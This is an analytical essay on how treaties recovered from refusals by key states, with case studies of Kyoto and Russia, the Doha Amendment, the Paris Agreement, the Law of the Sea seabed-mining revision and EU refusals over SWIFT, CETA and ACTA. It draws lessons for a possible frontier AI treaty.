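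Under these caps, the listed countries could together claim about 70 million tonnes a year, including 58 million for Russia, Japan and Canada. If every country had claimed its maximum, the credits would have equaled nearly 3 percent of the 1990 carbon dioxide emissions of the industrialized countries other than the United States, a large amount for a treaty that aimed at an overall cut of 5 percent.

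Japan also won a concession on enforcement. It and several other countries objected to legally binding penalties, and the Bonn agreement postponed the question. Under article 18, binding penalties require an amendment to the protocol, but the parties eventually adopted their compliance rules by an ordinary decision. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall, plus 30 percent, in the next period, but its legal duty to do so remained doubtful.

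None of this required a new text. Article 26 bans reservations, and an amendment would have sent the protocol back to parliaments that had already approved it. But the drafters had left the forest rules to later decisions, so the negotiators could offer more to the countries they needed without asking any country to ratify again. They would have had much less to offer if the treaty had fixed every number in its articles.

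### Russia's second round of bargaining

On May 23, 2002, Iceland became the 55th state to ratify. The European Union and its 15 member states followed on May 31, and Japan on June 4. On June 5 Australia's prime minister, John Howard, announced that Australia would not ratify. His refusal cut the margin to 6.8 percent, so Japan would have had a veto of its own if it had not ratified the day before.

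By the end of 2003, the industrialized countries that had ratified accounted for about 44 percent of the emissions. Even if Australia had reversed its decision not to ratify, the total would have stayed below the threshold, so the protocol needed either Russia or the United States.

Russia had already received its forest credits but had promised nothing in return. It also had less reason to hurry than in 1997. Its emissions were far below its target, so it had expected to sell its unused allowances to countries that were over theirs, and the United States would have been the biggest buyer. President Vladimir Putin's economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, campaigned against the protocol, arguing that it would slow Russian growth. In December 2003 he said that Russia would not ratify it in its existing form.

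Russia also wanted the European Union's support for joining the World Trade Organization, and the two sides settled the terms of that support in May 2004. Putin said that the EU had met Russia halfway and that this would help Russia's position on Kyoto. The Duma, the lower house of parliament, approved the protocol in October by 334 votes to 73. Russia deposited its instrument of ratification on November 18, and the protocol took effect ninety days later, on February 16, 2005.

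It is hard to tell how much Russia gained from its veto. The EU had its own reasons to want the trade deal, in which Russia agreed to raise gas prices for Russian industry. The extra 15 million tonnes of forest credit added to a surplus of allowances that Russia was already unlikely to sell in full. The veto probably gained Russia less than the negotiators feared in 2001. But Marrakesh was a poor bargain for the other countries, because they could have made the extra credit conditional on Russia ratifying by a certain date.

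### The Doha Amendment: in force for one day

The first targets ran out at the end of 2012. That December, at a conference in Doha, the parties adopted an amendment with new targets for 2013 to 2020. The countries taking part aimed to cut their emissions to 18 percent below the 1990 level. Fewer countries took part than before, because Canada was about to leave the protocol, and Japan, Russia and New Zealand stayed in it but refused new targets.

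Amendments have a different threshold from the original treaty. Under article 20, an amendment takes effect ninety days after three quarters of the parties have accepted it, and it binds only those that have. Three quarters meant 144 acceptances, with no condition on emissions. No single country could block the amendment, but most of the governments whose acceptance it needed had no target under it and so had little reason to put it before their parliaments.

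It took almost eight years for enough countries to accept the amendment. IISD, a Canadian research institute, lists 15 acceptances between August 2019 and October 2020, all from countries with no target to meet, such as Zambia, Guatemala, Jordan and Niue, a Pacific island state with fewer than 2,000 people. Jamaica accepted on October 1, 2020, and Nigeria on October 2, hours before the deadline, according to Climate Home News' *Nigeria, Jamaica bring closure to the Kyoto Protocol era, in last-minute dash* (2020). Nigeria's acceptance was the 144th, and if it had come a day later, the amendment would have taken effect after its own targets had expired. The amendment instead took effect on December 31, the last day of the period it governed, as the European Commission's *Entry into force of the Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol* (2020) confirmed.

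The delay did less harm than one might expect. The parties had agreed that any of them could apply the amendment provisionally, and the European Union wrote its targets into its own laws before the amendment took effect. But the countries that acted did so by choice. The new targets had no legal force for eight years, so no government could have accused another of breaking them during that time.

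### Why the Paris Agreement was faster

The Paris Agreement of December 2015 has nearly the same clause. It required 55 parties that together produced at least 55 percent of emissions. It took effect on November 4, 2016, less than eleven months after its adoption, while Kyoto had taken more than seven years.

Part of the difference is that the 55 percent threshold in the Paris Agreement counts the whole world's greenhouse gas emissions, so each country's share is smaller. China had about 20 percent in the official figures, the United States 18 and Russia 7.5. China and the United States together could not have blocked the agreement without a third country, and only Russia's share was large enough, by about half a percentage point. No government could therefore expect much in return for being the last to ratify.

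The Paris Agreement's obligations were also much easier to accept. Each country chooses its own target and has no legal duty to reach it. In the last hours of the talks, American lawyers had one "shall" changed to "should", because a binding duty to cut emissions might have required a vote in the Senate. President Obama could then join by executive agreement. He and President Xi deposited their countries' instruments on the same day in September 2016, so neither had to go first. Governments also joined without waiting for the detailed rules this time. They finished most of those in 2018, two years after the agreement took effect.

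Supporters of the Paris Agreement wanted it in force before the American election in November 2016, because Donald Trump had promised to withdraw the United States. A party cannot give notice of withdrawal until three years after the agreement takes effect for it, and must then wait another year. If the agreement took effect before the election, a new president would be unable to leave it for most of a term. The European Union usually waits for all its members to be ready before depositing its instrument of ratification for a mixed agreement, but in October 2016 it deposited alongside the few that were ready, which brought the total share of emissions past 55 percent. Trump announced the withdrawal in 2017, but it did not take effect until November 4, 2020, the day after the next election.

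I don't think the threshold explains most of this. If the agreement had included binding targets like Kyoto's, the United States would have needed Senate consent or a new law to join, and the agreement would probably have taken effect without the United States, if at all.

### Protection from competitors, and the price of it

Supporters of share thresholds argue that no country should have to bear the costs of a treaty that does not bind its main competitors. A share threshold makes ratification conditional. The EU and Japan could ratify in 2002 knowing that the protocol would not bind them until enough other industrialized countries had joined. Without the threshold, each might have waited for the other to ratify first.

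Kyoto's threshold gave countries only weak assurance that their competitors would be bound too. When the protocol took effect, Japanese manufacturers faced limits that their American and Chinese rivals did not. To be sure that the United States would be bound, Japan would have needed a threshold above 63.9 percent, which would have given Washington a veto. Any share threshold high enough to guarantee a particular country's participation also lets that country stop the treaty from taking effect. Drafters who want the guarantee have to accept the veto, as the test-ban treaty's negotiators did when they named 44 states that had to ratify. A threshold based on shares of AI compute would present the same choice.

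Critics say that these clauses reward the last large country to ratify. Kyoto's history supports that criticism, though the harm was moderate. If the protocol had required only 55 parties, Iceland's ratification would have brought it into force on August 21, 2002. The emissions condition delayed it by two and a half years. Russia, which had already obtained more forest credit, used its position during the delay to get a better trade deal. The delay was tolerable because the emission limits did not apply until 2008. A similar delay would do far more damage to a treaty whose limits were supposed to apply at once, such as a cap on training runs.

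On balance, the clause seems to have served Kyoto's supporters well. A simple count of states might have brought the protocol into force with hardly any of the large emitters, and the 75 percent threshold that Japan and Canada wanted would have kept it from entering into force at all. The 55 percent threshold allowed for one very large refusal but not two, which gave Russia its leverage. Drafters who expect a particular country to refuse can calculate beforehand who would then hold a veto.

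The threshold's protection also ends once the treaty takes effect. Canada left Kyoto in December 2012, and the protocol stayed in force. It would have done so even if withdrawals had brought the total below 55 percent, because under article 55 of the Vienna Convention a treaty does not end merely because it falls below the numbers it needed to enter into force. A government that wanted lasting protection would need a clause suspending its own obligations if a named competitor withdrew. Kyoto has no such clause, so a party's only remedy was to leave as well, on a year's notice and not before the protocol had bound it for three years.

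## The Law of the Sea: rewriting the part that industrial states refused

Kyoto's negotiators could offer Japan and Russia more forest credit because the protocol left the forest rules to later decisions. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea was much harder to adjust because the 1982 text itself contained detailed rules on deep-seabed mining, and hardly any industrial state would ratify it. In July 1994, less than four months before the convention took effect, governments adopted a second treaty that overrode those rules. Most industrial states then joined. The United States still has not, and its government is now considering whether to license mining outside the convention.

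### What Part XI required

Part XI of the convention deals with the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction. Most of the convention covers other subjects, such as fishing zones and the passage of ships through straits. Potato-sized nodules containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese lie on parts of this seabed. Part XI declares the seabed and its minerals "the common heritage of mankind". Anyone who wants to mine there needs a contract from the International Seabed Authority, to which every party to the convention belongs.

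The International Seabed Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention and the Implementation Agreement* (2025) prints the original rules beside the ones that replaced them. Under the original rules, a company would have to propose an area large enough for two mines and hand over its survey data. The Authority would reserve half the area for developing countries or for the Enterprise, a mining company that the Authority would own. States would provide half of the Enterprise's initial funds, according to a *Background Paper concerning the difficulties raised at the last Informal Consultation* (1991).

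The Enterprise would also need technology, so contractors had to make their mining technology available to it on "fair and reasonable commercial terms" whenever the Authority asked. A contractor could use another firm's equipment that was not for sale on the open market only if that firm promised in writing to make it available to the Enterprise on the same terms. These duties would last until the Enterprise had been producing commercially for ten years.

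To protect countries that mined the same metals on land, Part XI limited seabed production for up to 25 years. The ceiling was the growth in world nickel consumption over the five years before the first seabed mine opened, plus 60 percent of the growth after that. Suppose the world used 700,000 tonnes of nickel at the start of those five years and consumption grew by 3 percent a year. All the seabed mines together could then have produced about 126,000 tonnes in the first year. The Enterprise had first claim on 38,000 tonnes, and no mine could produce more than 46,500, so the remaining 88,000 tonnes would not quite have been enough for two full-size private mines.

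Contractors also had to pay fees to the Authority and give it a share of their production or profits. The Authority would divide the proceeds among states, with particular regard to the needs of developing countries.

### Why the states with the technology refused

The conference adopted the convention on April 30, 1982, by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted no, and Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union abstained. President Ronald Reagan said in a statement (Reagan Library, 1982) that the states that voted no or abstained produced more than 60 percent of the world's gross national product.

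Reagan supported most of the convention but refused to sign it because of Part XI. He objected to the forced transfer of private technology, to rules that would deter mining, and to the lack of assured access for qualified companies. He also thought the United States would have too little say in the Authority's decisions. The Authority's executive Council had 36 members and made most of its important decisions by a two-thirds or three-quarters majority. If everyone voted, at least ten members were needed to block such a decision, and the Western industrial states could not count on having ten.

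The rule on amendments was even harder for an American president to defend. Fifteen years after commercial mining began, a conference would review the system. If it reached no agreement within five years, three quarters of the parties could adopt amendments. These would bind every party once three quarters had ratified them. The United States could therefore have been bound by amendments that the Senate had rejected.

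Other industrial states took a similar view of the mining rules. Britain's government told Parliament in December 1982 that it could not ratify unless the rules became satisfactory (Hansard, 1982). France and Japan signed but did not ratify.

These states lost little at first by refusing. Congress had passed a seabed mining law in 1980, and American officials issued four exploration licenses under it in 1984. Several allies passed similar laws and agreed to respect one another's claims. Reagan also acknowledged that demand for the minerals did not yet justify mining them.

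### Sixty ratifications, almost none from industrial states

The convention would take effect a year after the 60th ratification, whichever states had ratified. By 1990 more than 40 states had, and Iceland was the only rich industrial country among them. If nothing changed, the convention would take effect without the countries that could mine the seabed or pay for most of the Authority.

Both sides had reasons to avoid that. Developing countries would have had to pay for an Authority and an Enterprise without help from industrial members. The industrial states wanted the convention's other provisions in force, and their mining companies wanted rights that other countries would recognize. The end of the Cold War had also made market rules more acceptable, and commercial mining now looked decades away, so neither side would give up much immediate income.

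UN Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar began informal consultations in July 1990. The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* describes 15 meetings over four years. Participants started with a list of nine difficulties, including costs, voting, technology and production limits. By the end of 1991 they had outlined solutions to most of these. From 1992 the talks were open to every country, and 75 to 90 delegations usually attended.

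In April 1993 delegations turned to the legal form of the changes. The options included a protocol amending the convention, an agreement on how to interpret it, and a temporary arrangement until mining became practical. Delegations agreed that the result had to be legally binding and that two mining regimes must not exist side by side. They also had to respect the position of states that had already ratified. That August several developed and developing states circulated an unofficial draft, known as the "boat paper", which became the basis of the final text.

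Guyana deposited the 60th ratification on November 16, 1993, which gave the negotiators a year before the convention took effect. They left the two hardest questions, voting and the Enterprise, until the spring of 1994. On July 28 the UN General Assembly adopted the new agreement by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions. Russia, which abstained, had complained that the draft left out several of its proposals.

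### What the 1994 Agreement changed

The UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994) set aside some of the 1982 provisions and changed how others worked.

| | 1982 text | 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Ceiling tied to nickel consumption | No ceiling; commercial principles and world trade rules, with limits on subsidies |
| Technology | Compulsory transfer on request | Purchase on the open market or joint ventures; states promise to cooperate if that fails |
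| The Enterprise | States finance its first mine | No duty to finance it; it must start through joint ventures and follow the same rules as other miners |
| Payments | Detailed charges in the treaty | General principles, with rates similar to those for mining on land |
| Help for land-based producers | Compensation or other assistance | A fund limited to contractors' payments and voluntary contributions |
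| Later changes | Review conference could bind every party by three quarters | No such conference; the Council must first agree by consensus |

The Agreement also gave the large industrial states more control over the Council. The Council still has 36 members, who first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can decide most matters by a two-thirds majority, unless a majority of any "chamber" opposes the decision. Major consumers of the minerals, major investors in seabed mining and major exporters each form a chamber of four, and the developing countries elected to the other seats form a larger one. Three states in a chamber of four can therefore block a decision that the other 33 members support.

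One consumer seat on the Council is reserved for the United States, if it wants the seat, because it had the largest economy on the day the convention took effect. That date is fixed, so China cannot claim the seat even if its economy becomes larger. If the United States joined the convention, it could use the seat to block any amendment to Part XI. An amendment that passed the Council could bind even a party that had not ratified it, so a veto in the Council would protect the United States better than the Senate's power to refuse ratification.

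Miners also gained more secure access. If the Authority's technical commission recommends a mining plan, the Council can reject it only by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority in every chamber, so two votes in a four-member chamber can save the plan. If the Council does not decide within 60 days, the plan normally passes. A country whose company intends to mine can also demand that the Council finish the mining rules within two years. If the Council misses that deadline, it must still consider the company's application.

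The developing countries kept the Authority, the reserved sites and the principle of sharing revenue. In the debate on the day of adoption, one delegate said that the compromises had not eroded the idea of a common heritage (UN General Assembly, 1994). The principle survived, but the Agreement removed most of the practical means by which poorer countries could have become miners themselves.

### How one treaty overrode another

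The drafters called their text an agreement on "implementation", although it plainly changed the convention. Article 2 requires parties to read the two texts as a single instrument and gives the Agreement priority wherever they conflict. An ordinary amending protocol could have left the early parties under the old mining rules while Germany or Japan joined under the new ones.

Article 4 made it easy to bind new members to the Agreement. Any state that ratifies the convention after July 28, 1994, automatically accepts the Agreement too, and no state can join the Agreement without joining the convention.

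Article 5 gave states that had already ratified the Convention a simpler way to join the Agreement. A government that signed under this procedure would be bound twelve months after adoption without doing anything more, unless it had notified the UN that it wanted to ratify in the usual way. This spared governments a second round of paperwork and, where their constitutions allowed it, a second vote in parliament.

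The Agreement had a stricter condition for entry into force than the convention. It needed 40 states to join, including at least seven that had invested early in seabed mining or whose companies had done so. Five of those seven had to be developed countries. If the developed countries had stayed out, the developing countries would have gained nothing from their concessions.

The drafters did not expect to meet this condition by November 1994, so they relied on provisional application. Any state that had voted for the Agreement would apply it from November 16, when the convention took effect, unless it objected in writing. The Authority therefore never had to operate under the original rules. If too few investor states had joined within four years, provisional application would have ended and the original rules would probably have applied. The Agreement met its condition in time and took full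 effect on July 28, 1996.

States applying the agreement provisionally could also be temporary members of the Authority. The United States was a temporary member for four years, until November 1998, without the Senate's consent.

### Most industrial states joined, but the United States did not

Germany joined the convention in 1994, Japan, France and China in 1996, and Russia and Britain in 1997. It now has 172 parties, including the European Union, and 155 of them have also joined the Agreement. The 155 include Cambodia, whose accession in February 2026 appears in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement relating to the Implementation of Part XI*. The other 17 ratified the convention early and never formally accepted the changes, but they take part in the Authority under the new rules, so the legal gap has mattered little.

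The Clinton administration signed the Agreement and sent both treaties to the Senate in October 1994. The Foreign Relations Committee endorsed them in 2004 and 2007, but the full Senate has never voted on them. In 2012, 34 Republican senators said they opposed ratification, just enough to block approval.

The Agreement answered most of the objections in Reagan's 1982 statement, but there were others. The Heritage Foundation's *Law of the Sea Treaty No Better Today Than During Reagan Years*, written by an opponent of the convention, quotes a June 1982 diary entry in which Reagan said he had decided not to sign "even without seabed mining provisions". Later opponents also objected to the convention's compulsory dispute settlement and its payments on oil from the outer continental shelf, neither of which the Agreement changed. The negotiators had satisfied an American administration but not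 the third of the Senate that could block ratification.

Senators also had little to lose by waiting. The United States treats the convention's navigation rules as customary law and claims a 200-mile economic zone, as the parties do.

#### Mining outside the Authority

For three decades the American absence had little effect on seabed mining, because nobody was mining commercially. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under the 1980 law. In January 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) began letting companies apply to explore and to mine commercially at the same time. The next day an American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for 65,000 square kilometers of the Pacific seabed, according to The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). The company's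 subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga hold exploration contracts from the Authority for part of that area.

At least seven companies have now applied to NOAA, according to *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, an analysis by Alberts and Alegría for the environmental news site Mongabay. In the main nodule field, between Mexico and Hawaii, the areas they have requested or already hold under American law are together about half the size of those the Authority has designated for mining activities. Some of the companies' areas overlap with sites reserved to benefit developing countries.

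The Metals Company said in November that it expected NOAA's decision on its application by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Conservation groups have already sued over an earlier step in the process. The American government argues that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas and that a treaty it never joined cannot take that freedom away. The Authority and the European Commission disagree. Their case is stronger against companies that also operate in member countries, because article 137 forbids those countries to recognize rights to minerals mined outside the treaty's system. A company with an American permit might therefore struggle to process or sell its metal abroad.

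The Authority has not made its own route more attractive. Its annual session ended in July 2026 without agreement on mining rules, and more than 45 states want a moratorium, according to finanzen.at's *Tiefseebergbau* (2026). It has also been investigating the two Metals Company subsidiaries. The Metals Company's *TMC Welcomes Unanimous Decisions by International Tribunal* (2026) reported that a chamber of the law of the sea tribunal, also in July, ordered the Authority to give both subsidiaries due process.

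### A model for frontier AI?

A frontier AI treaty could face a similar division. Countries without leading developers might ask for access to models, cheap compute or a share of the revenue in return for accepting limits and inspections. They could outvote the United States and China at a conference, as the developing countries outvoted the industrial states in 1982. But a promise of access would have little value if the countries that own the technology stayed outside the treaty.

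Developing countries made most of the concessions that brought the industrial states in. They had accepted the navigation rights that the naval powers wanted as part of a package that included Part XI. In 1994 the naval powers kept those rights, while the developing countries gave up guaranteed technology, production limits and funding for the Enterprise. Even the reserved sites have partly benefited foreign investors, since The Metals Company works in some of them through Nauru and Tonga.

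The bargain was still defensible. Without industrial members, the Enterprise would probably have had no money, and the developing countries would have held rights they could not use. Commercial mining has still not begun, so they have not yet lost any revenue by giving way. Concessions in an AI treaty would be much more expensive, because leading developers already earn large sums from their models. A government asked to give up a share of that income would know roughly how much it was losing.

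The legal technique would be useful if a few important states refused an AI treaty that many others had already ratified. A second agreement could take priority over the first, and the early parties could accept it by signing and then not objecting for a year. The technique would be less useful if the United States or China were among the early parties, because China would need a second vote and the US Senate would be unlikely to let silence count as its consent.

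Timing is the largest difference. Governments could spend twelve years revising Part XI, and another three decades without the United States, because commercial seabed mining had not begun. Governments negotiating a cap on training runs would not have that time, because companies are already building larger models.

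## The European Union: refusals by the European Parliament and by Wallonia

The European Union has settled two refusals within months, while industrial states waited twelve years for new seabed mining rules. In February 2010 the European Parliament refused an agreement that gave the US Treasury access to European bank data, and it approved a new version five months later. In October 2016 Wallonia, the French-speaking south of Belgium, refused a trade agreement with Canada, and negotiators persuaded it to accept the agreement in two weeks. But when the Parliament refused an anti-counterfeiting agreement in 2012, nobody tried to renegotiate it.

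### How the EU approves a treaty

The European Commission, the EU's executive, usually negotiates for the Union after the Council (the ministers of the member governments) authorizes the talks. The Council then decides whether to sign, and can order at the same time that the agreement apply provisionally. Most major agreements then need the Parliament's consent. Finally, the Council "concludes" the agreement, the EU's equivalent of ratification. The AI convention took this route between 2024 and 2026.

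The Parliament can approve or refuse an agreement but cannot amend it, according to a background note in Scoop's *European Parliament Rejects ACTA*. It can also delay an agreement by asking the EU's Court of Justice whether the agreement is compatible with the EU's own treaties. In January 2026 it voted 334 to 324 to do this with a trade agreement with Mercosur, a South American bloc, the Los Angeles Times reported in *EU lawmakers vote to hold up Mercosur trade agreement over legal concerns* (2026). The Commission still went ahead with provisional application, which the Council had authorized by qualified majority, without waiting for the court or the Parliament, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgian francophone MEPs accuse Commission of 'forcing through' Mercosur deal*.

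Every member state must also ratify a mixed agreement, because it covers matters that the states still control. Belgium's regions and language communities conduct their own foreign relations on the subjects they govern, so the federal government needs their authority to sign such an agreement and their parliaments' approval to ratify it. Wallonia, with about 3.6 million people, could therefore stop an agreement between Canada and a union of more than 500 million.

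### The bank-data agreement

To trace terrorist money after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury began ordering SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, to hand over records. SWIFT kept a copy of all its messages in the United States, so the Treasury could do this without Europe's agreement. On January 1, 2010, SWIFT began keeping many European messages only in Europe.

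On November 30, 2009, the Council had approved an interim agreement to keep the data flowing. One day later, the Lisbon Treaty took effect and gave the Parliament a veto over such agreements. Greens/EFA, a group in the Parliament that opposed the deal, accused the Council of sidelining members who asked difficult questions. The agreement was supposed to last nine months while the EU and the United States negotiated a permanent one, according to JURIST's *EU blocks agreement to share financial information with US* (2010). The interim agreement took effect provisionally on February 1, 2010, before the Parliament had voted.

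Ten days later the Parliament refused its consent by 378 votes to 196, with 31 abstentions. Members objected that the Treasury would receive data in bulk, mostly about people not suspected of anything, and that Europe would get too little in return. The refusal made the agreement legally void, according to Statewatch's *European Parliament votes down SWIFT agreement with the USA*. A motion to postpone the vote had failed by only 290 to 305. If eight members had switched sides on it, the agreement would have stayed in effect for the time being.

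The Parliament also proposed negotiating a new agreement. The Americans needed one, since they had lost access to the European data, and they made further concessions in the last week of the talks, as Pop, in *Sighs of relief as EU parliament approves ‘Swift’ deal*, reported. The second version contained four main safeguards:

- Europol, the EU's police agency, must check each American request for data before SWIFT may comply.
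- An overseer appointed by the EU works inside the Treasury in Washington and can block individual searches.
- People have fuller rights to have their data corrected and to seek redress if the Treasury misuses it.
- The Commission would study a European system that could search the data in Europe, which would end the bulk transfers.

The Parliament approved this version on July 8, 2010, by 484 votes to 109, with 12 abstentions (European Parliament, *EU/USA Agreement*, 2010). It took effect on August 1.

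#### Did the safeguards work?

Europol's check was weak at first. According to EUobserver, its supervisory body found the first four American requests "too general and abstract" to judge whether the data was necessary, but Europol had refused none of them. An inspection by the EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2019), found that Europol by then managed the checks well. But Europol relied on an annual American analysis of which data was useful, and it had never seen that analysis. Nothing in the process ensured that Europol and SWIFT received the same request.

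Europol also benefits from the program, which gives it a reason to approve the requests. Almost half of the leads from all searches go to Europol, according to the European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022), which covers the three years to November 2021. In that time Europol handled 33 requests, taking two days on average, and never had to ask for more information.

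The overseers in Washington, one for the EU and three appointed by SWIFT, have done better. Over the same three years they checked all 29,807 searches, questioned 697 and blocked 114 (about one in 260) for being too broad. The low rate of blocking could mean that the overseers were lenient, or that analysts wrote narrower searches because they knew someone would read them.

The right to redress is almost impossible to assess. Nobody had made a claim in the United States by the time of the European Commission review, more than eleven years after the agreement took effect. This is weak evidence that the Treasury had made no mistakes, because the agreement gives people no right to learn whether the Treasury holds their data. They can ask only for confirmation that the Treasury has respected their rights.

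Europe never built its own system. In 2013 the Commission concluded that the case for one was not clear enough, and the bulk transfers continued. That October, after press reports that American intelligence had tapped SWIFT directly, the Parliament voted by 280 to 254 to ask for the agreement's suspension. Although the agreement had needed the Parliament's consent to take effect, this vote was not binding, and the Commission declined to suspend it after receiving assurances from Washington.

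The refusal gained Europeans better supervision of the searches but only modestly reduced the data transferred. In *SWIFT agreement adopted by the European Parliament*, the digital rights group EDRi complained that members had abandoned the privacy standards they set in February. The complaint is largely fair, though the second agreement was still clearly better than the first. Negotiators of an AI treaty could copy the second agreement's most successful safeguard by letting independent overseers see each use inspectors make of a company's data and giving them the power to stop it.

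### Wallonia and the trade agreement with Canada

The EU and Canada finished negotiating their Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement (CETA) in 2014. The Commission believed the EU could approve it alone, but the member governments insisted on a mixed agreement, which each member state must also ratify. The part that requires national approval is mostly about investment, according to *The ratification of CETA in EU member states* (Hurrelmann 2023). CETA would let foreign investors bring claims against governments before a special court, and this became the main target of protests.

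On October 14, 2016, the Walloon parliament voted 46 to 16 against letting Belgium sign CETA, as Agence Europe's *Walloon parliament refuses to allow Belgian government to sign CETA* reported. Members of the parliament worried about the investor court and about competition for Walloon farmers. Every other EU government was ready to sign by October 22. The EU and Canada had to cancel a summit planned for October 27, but Belgium's governments reached a compromise that day. The regional parliaments approved it on October 28, and the EU and Canada signed CETA on October 30.

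The parties and the EU institutions left the text of CETA unchanged but added accompanying documents of very different legal weight, most of which appear in the Council of the European Union's *Statements to the Council minutes* (2016).

| Document | Who made it | Main content | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint interpretative instrument | The EU, its member states and Canada | How they understand CETA, including governments' right to regulate | Binding as a guide to interpretation, but cannot rewrite the text |
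| Statement on the investor court | Commission and Council | The court will not start until every member state has ratified; stricter rules for judges | A commitment by the EU side only |
| Statement on provisional application | Council | Application will end if a state's ratification fails for good and its government gives notice | A commitment by the EU side only; CETA lets either side end application |
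| Belgian declaration | Belgium | What its regions require before they ratify | A promise within Belgium and the EU; Canada owes nothing under it |

The instrument has the most legal force, which the Council's lawyers derived from article 31 of the Vienna Convention. But it probably did little to persuade Wallonia. According to CCPA, a Canadian research institute that opposed CETA, the parties had drafted the instrument before the crisis, and the final version was hardly different.

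Wallonia's real gain was the Belgian declaration, which allowed it to let Belgium sign CETA in 2016 and still refuse ratification later. In the declaration, Belgium promised to ask the Court of Justice whether the investor court was lawful. Wallonia and four other Belgian authorities announced that they did not intend to ratify CETA with the investor court as it stood, unless their parliaments decided otherwise. If any of them refused permanently, the federal government would have to notify the Council within a year.

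#### Nine years of provisional application

The European Parliament approved CETA in February 2017 by 408 votes to 254, according to TRT World's *EU lawmakers approve free trade deal with Canada*. More than 90 percent of the agreement's provisions have applied provisionally since that September, excluding the investor court and most investment protection.

Eighteen of the 27 member states have ratified the trade agreement with Canada. The other nine are Belgium, Bulgaria, Cyprus, France, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Italy and Poland, according to CP24's *Brussels removed talk of ratifying Canada trade deal in EU summit text* (2026). Slovenia's parliament approved the agreement in September 2026, three years after Germany ratified it. Hungary's new government introduced a ratification bill on November 30, according to CP24's *Hungary's new government tables legislation to ratify EU trade deal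 with Canada* (2026). Canada's ambassador to the EU expects four or five more countries to move toward ratification within a year.

Wallonia approved CETA on June 17, 2026. The Court of Justice had found the investor court lawful in 2019. The centrist party now called Les Engagés, which had opposed CETA in 2016, voted for it this time, while the Socialists still voted against it, according to The Brussels Times' *CETA debate erupts into a heated dispute in Parliament* and BRF's *Wallonisches Regionalparlament gibt Ceta grünes Licht*. Members of parliament also had almost nine years of results to consider. An employers' representative told hearings that Wallonia sold nearly five times as much to Canada in 2025 as it bought, according to The Brussels Times' *Walloon Parliament begins hearings on CETA ratification*. Farmers' groups still complained of unfair competition from producers subject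 to looser rules.

Two other parliamentary chambers have voted against CETA without stopping it. Cyprus's parliament rejected it in 2020, and the French Senate did so in 2024, five years after the lower house had approved it. Neither government has notified the Council that ratification has permanently failed, and provisional application ends only after such a notice. A government that supports the agreement can therefore lose the vote in parliament and keep provisional application going by not sending the notice. Jan Wouters, a law professor, warned Canadian senators that one such notice could end the whole agreement, but the ambassador considered this highly unlikely.

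Another weakness of the arrangement is that Canada had no way to make Bulgaria or Romania ratify in return for visa concessions. In 2016 Bulgaria declared that it would not complete its ratification until Canada lifted visa requirements for all Bulgarians. Canada did so in December 2017, but Bulgaria still has not ratified. Romania made a similar request and ratified in 2020. Likewise, the Kyoto parties gave Russia forest credits without setting a date for its ratification.

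Provisional application gave most exporters what they wanted and let Wallonia judge the agreement by its effects. It also removed much of the pressure to finish ratifying it. The delay matters mainly to investors, who lack a single standard of protection across the EU.

### The anti-counterfeiting agreement

The EU, the United States, Japan and eight other countries negotiated the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, or ACTA, to enforce copyrights, patents and trademarks more strictly. The EU and 22 of its member states signed it in January 2012. Large street protests followed, and a petition against the agreement gathered more than two million signatures. Critics feared that ACTA would restrict internet users, and they objected to the secrecy of the negotiations.

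*Vote against ACTA* (Jasserand, 2012) reports that five of the Parliament's committees advised against the agreement. The Commission had asked the Court of Justice for an opinion, and conservative members tried to postpone the vote until the court had ruled. They failed, and on July 4 the Parliament refused its consent by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions. According to the European Parliament, David Martin, the British member who had prepared its recommendation, considered the text too vague and open to misinterpretation.

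The European Parliament's refusal kept both the EU and its member states out of ACTA. In December the Commission withdrew its request to the court. The agreement needed six ratifications to take effect, and only Japan has ratified it.

### Why two agreements recovered and one did not

Europe lost very little by refusing ACTA. Officials had tried to reassure the public that the agreement would change nothing in European law, according to the Associated Press report *EU Parliament rejects ACTA anti-piracy treaty* (2012). If so, Europe could also do without the agreement. By contrast, the bank-data refusal immediately cut off a counterterrorism program, and Wallonia's refusal threatened the result of five years of trade talks just before a summit.

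The objections also differed. In 2010 the Parliament asked for a better agreement on bank data, and declarations could partly meet Wallonia's demands on CETA. Answering Martin's complaint that ACTA was too vague would have required rewriting much of the text. The Americans already expected to negotiate a permanent agreement on bank data within months, and nobody had signed CETA yet, but changing ACTA would have meant reopening a finished text with ten other governments, most of which had signed it.

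Three cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. The best explanation seems to be how much the other side stood to lose without an agreement, because that gave it a reason to make concessions. The EU would have some bargaining power over a frontier AI treaty for the same reason. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that chipmakers need to produce the most advanced AI chips, so the United States and China would have good reason to want the treaty to cover the EU's trade controls. They would have less reason to renegotiate it for a legislature that merely disliked the whole idea.

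### Which parts of an AI agreement would need national approval?

No court has ruled on how EU law would divide authority over a treaty limiting frontier AI between the EU and its member states. The likely division depends on how far the EU already regulates each subject in the treaty and on whether national security is involved.

| Part of the agreement | Who would probably have to approve it |
|---|---|
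| Safety rules for models that companies sell in Europe | The EU alone, because the AI Act covers them |
| Export controls on chips and chipmaking machines | Mostly the EU, which sets common export rules, though member states decide on individual licenses |
| A cap on civilian training runs | Unclear; the AI Act exempts most research before release, but developers must report the largest runs to the Commission |
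| Foreign inspections of data centers | The EU for civilian sites, if it can regulate them; member states for military and intelligence sites |
| Limits on military and intelligence models | Member states |
| A court where companies could claim compensation from governments | Both, if it took cases away from national courts |

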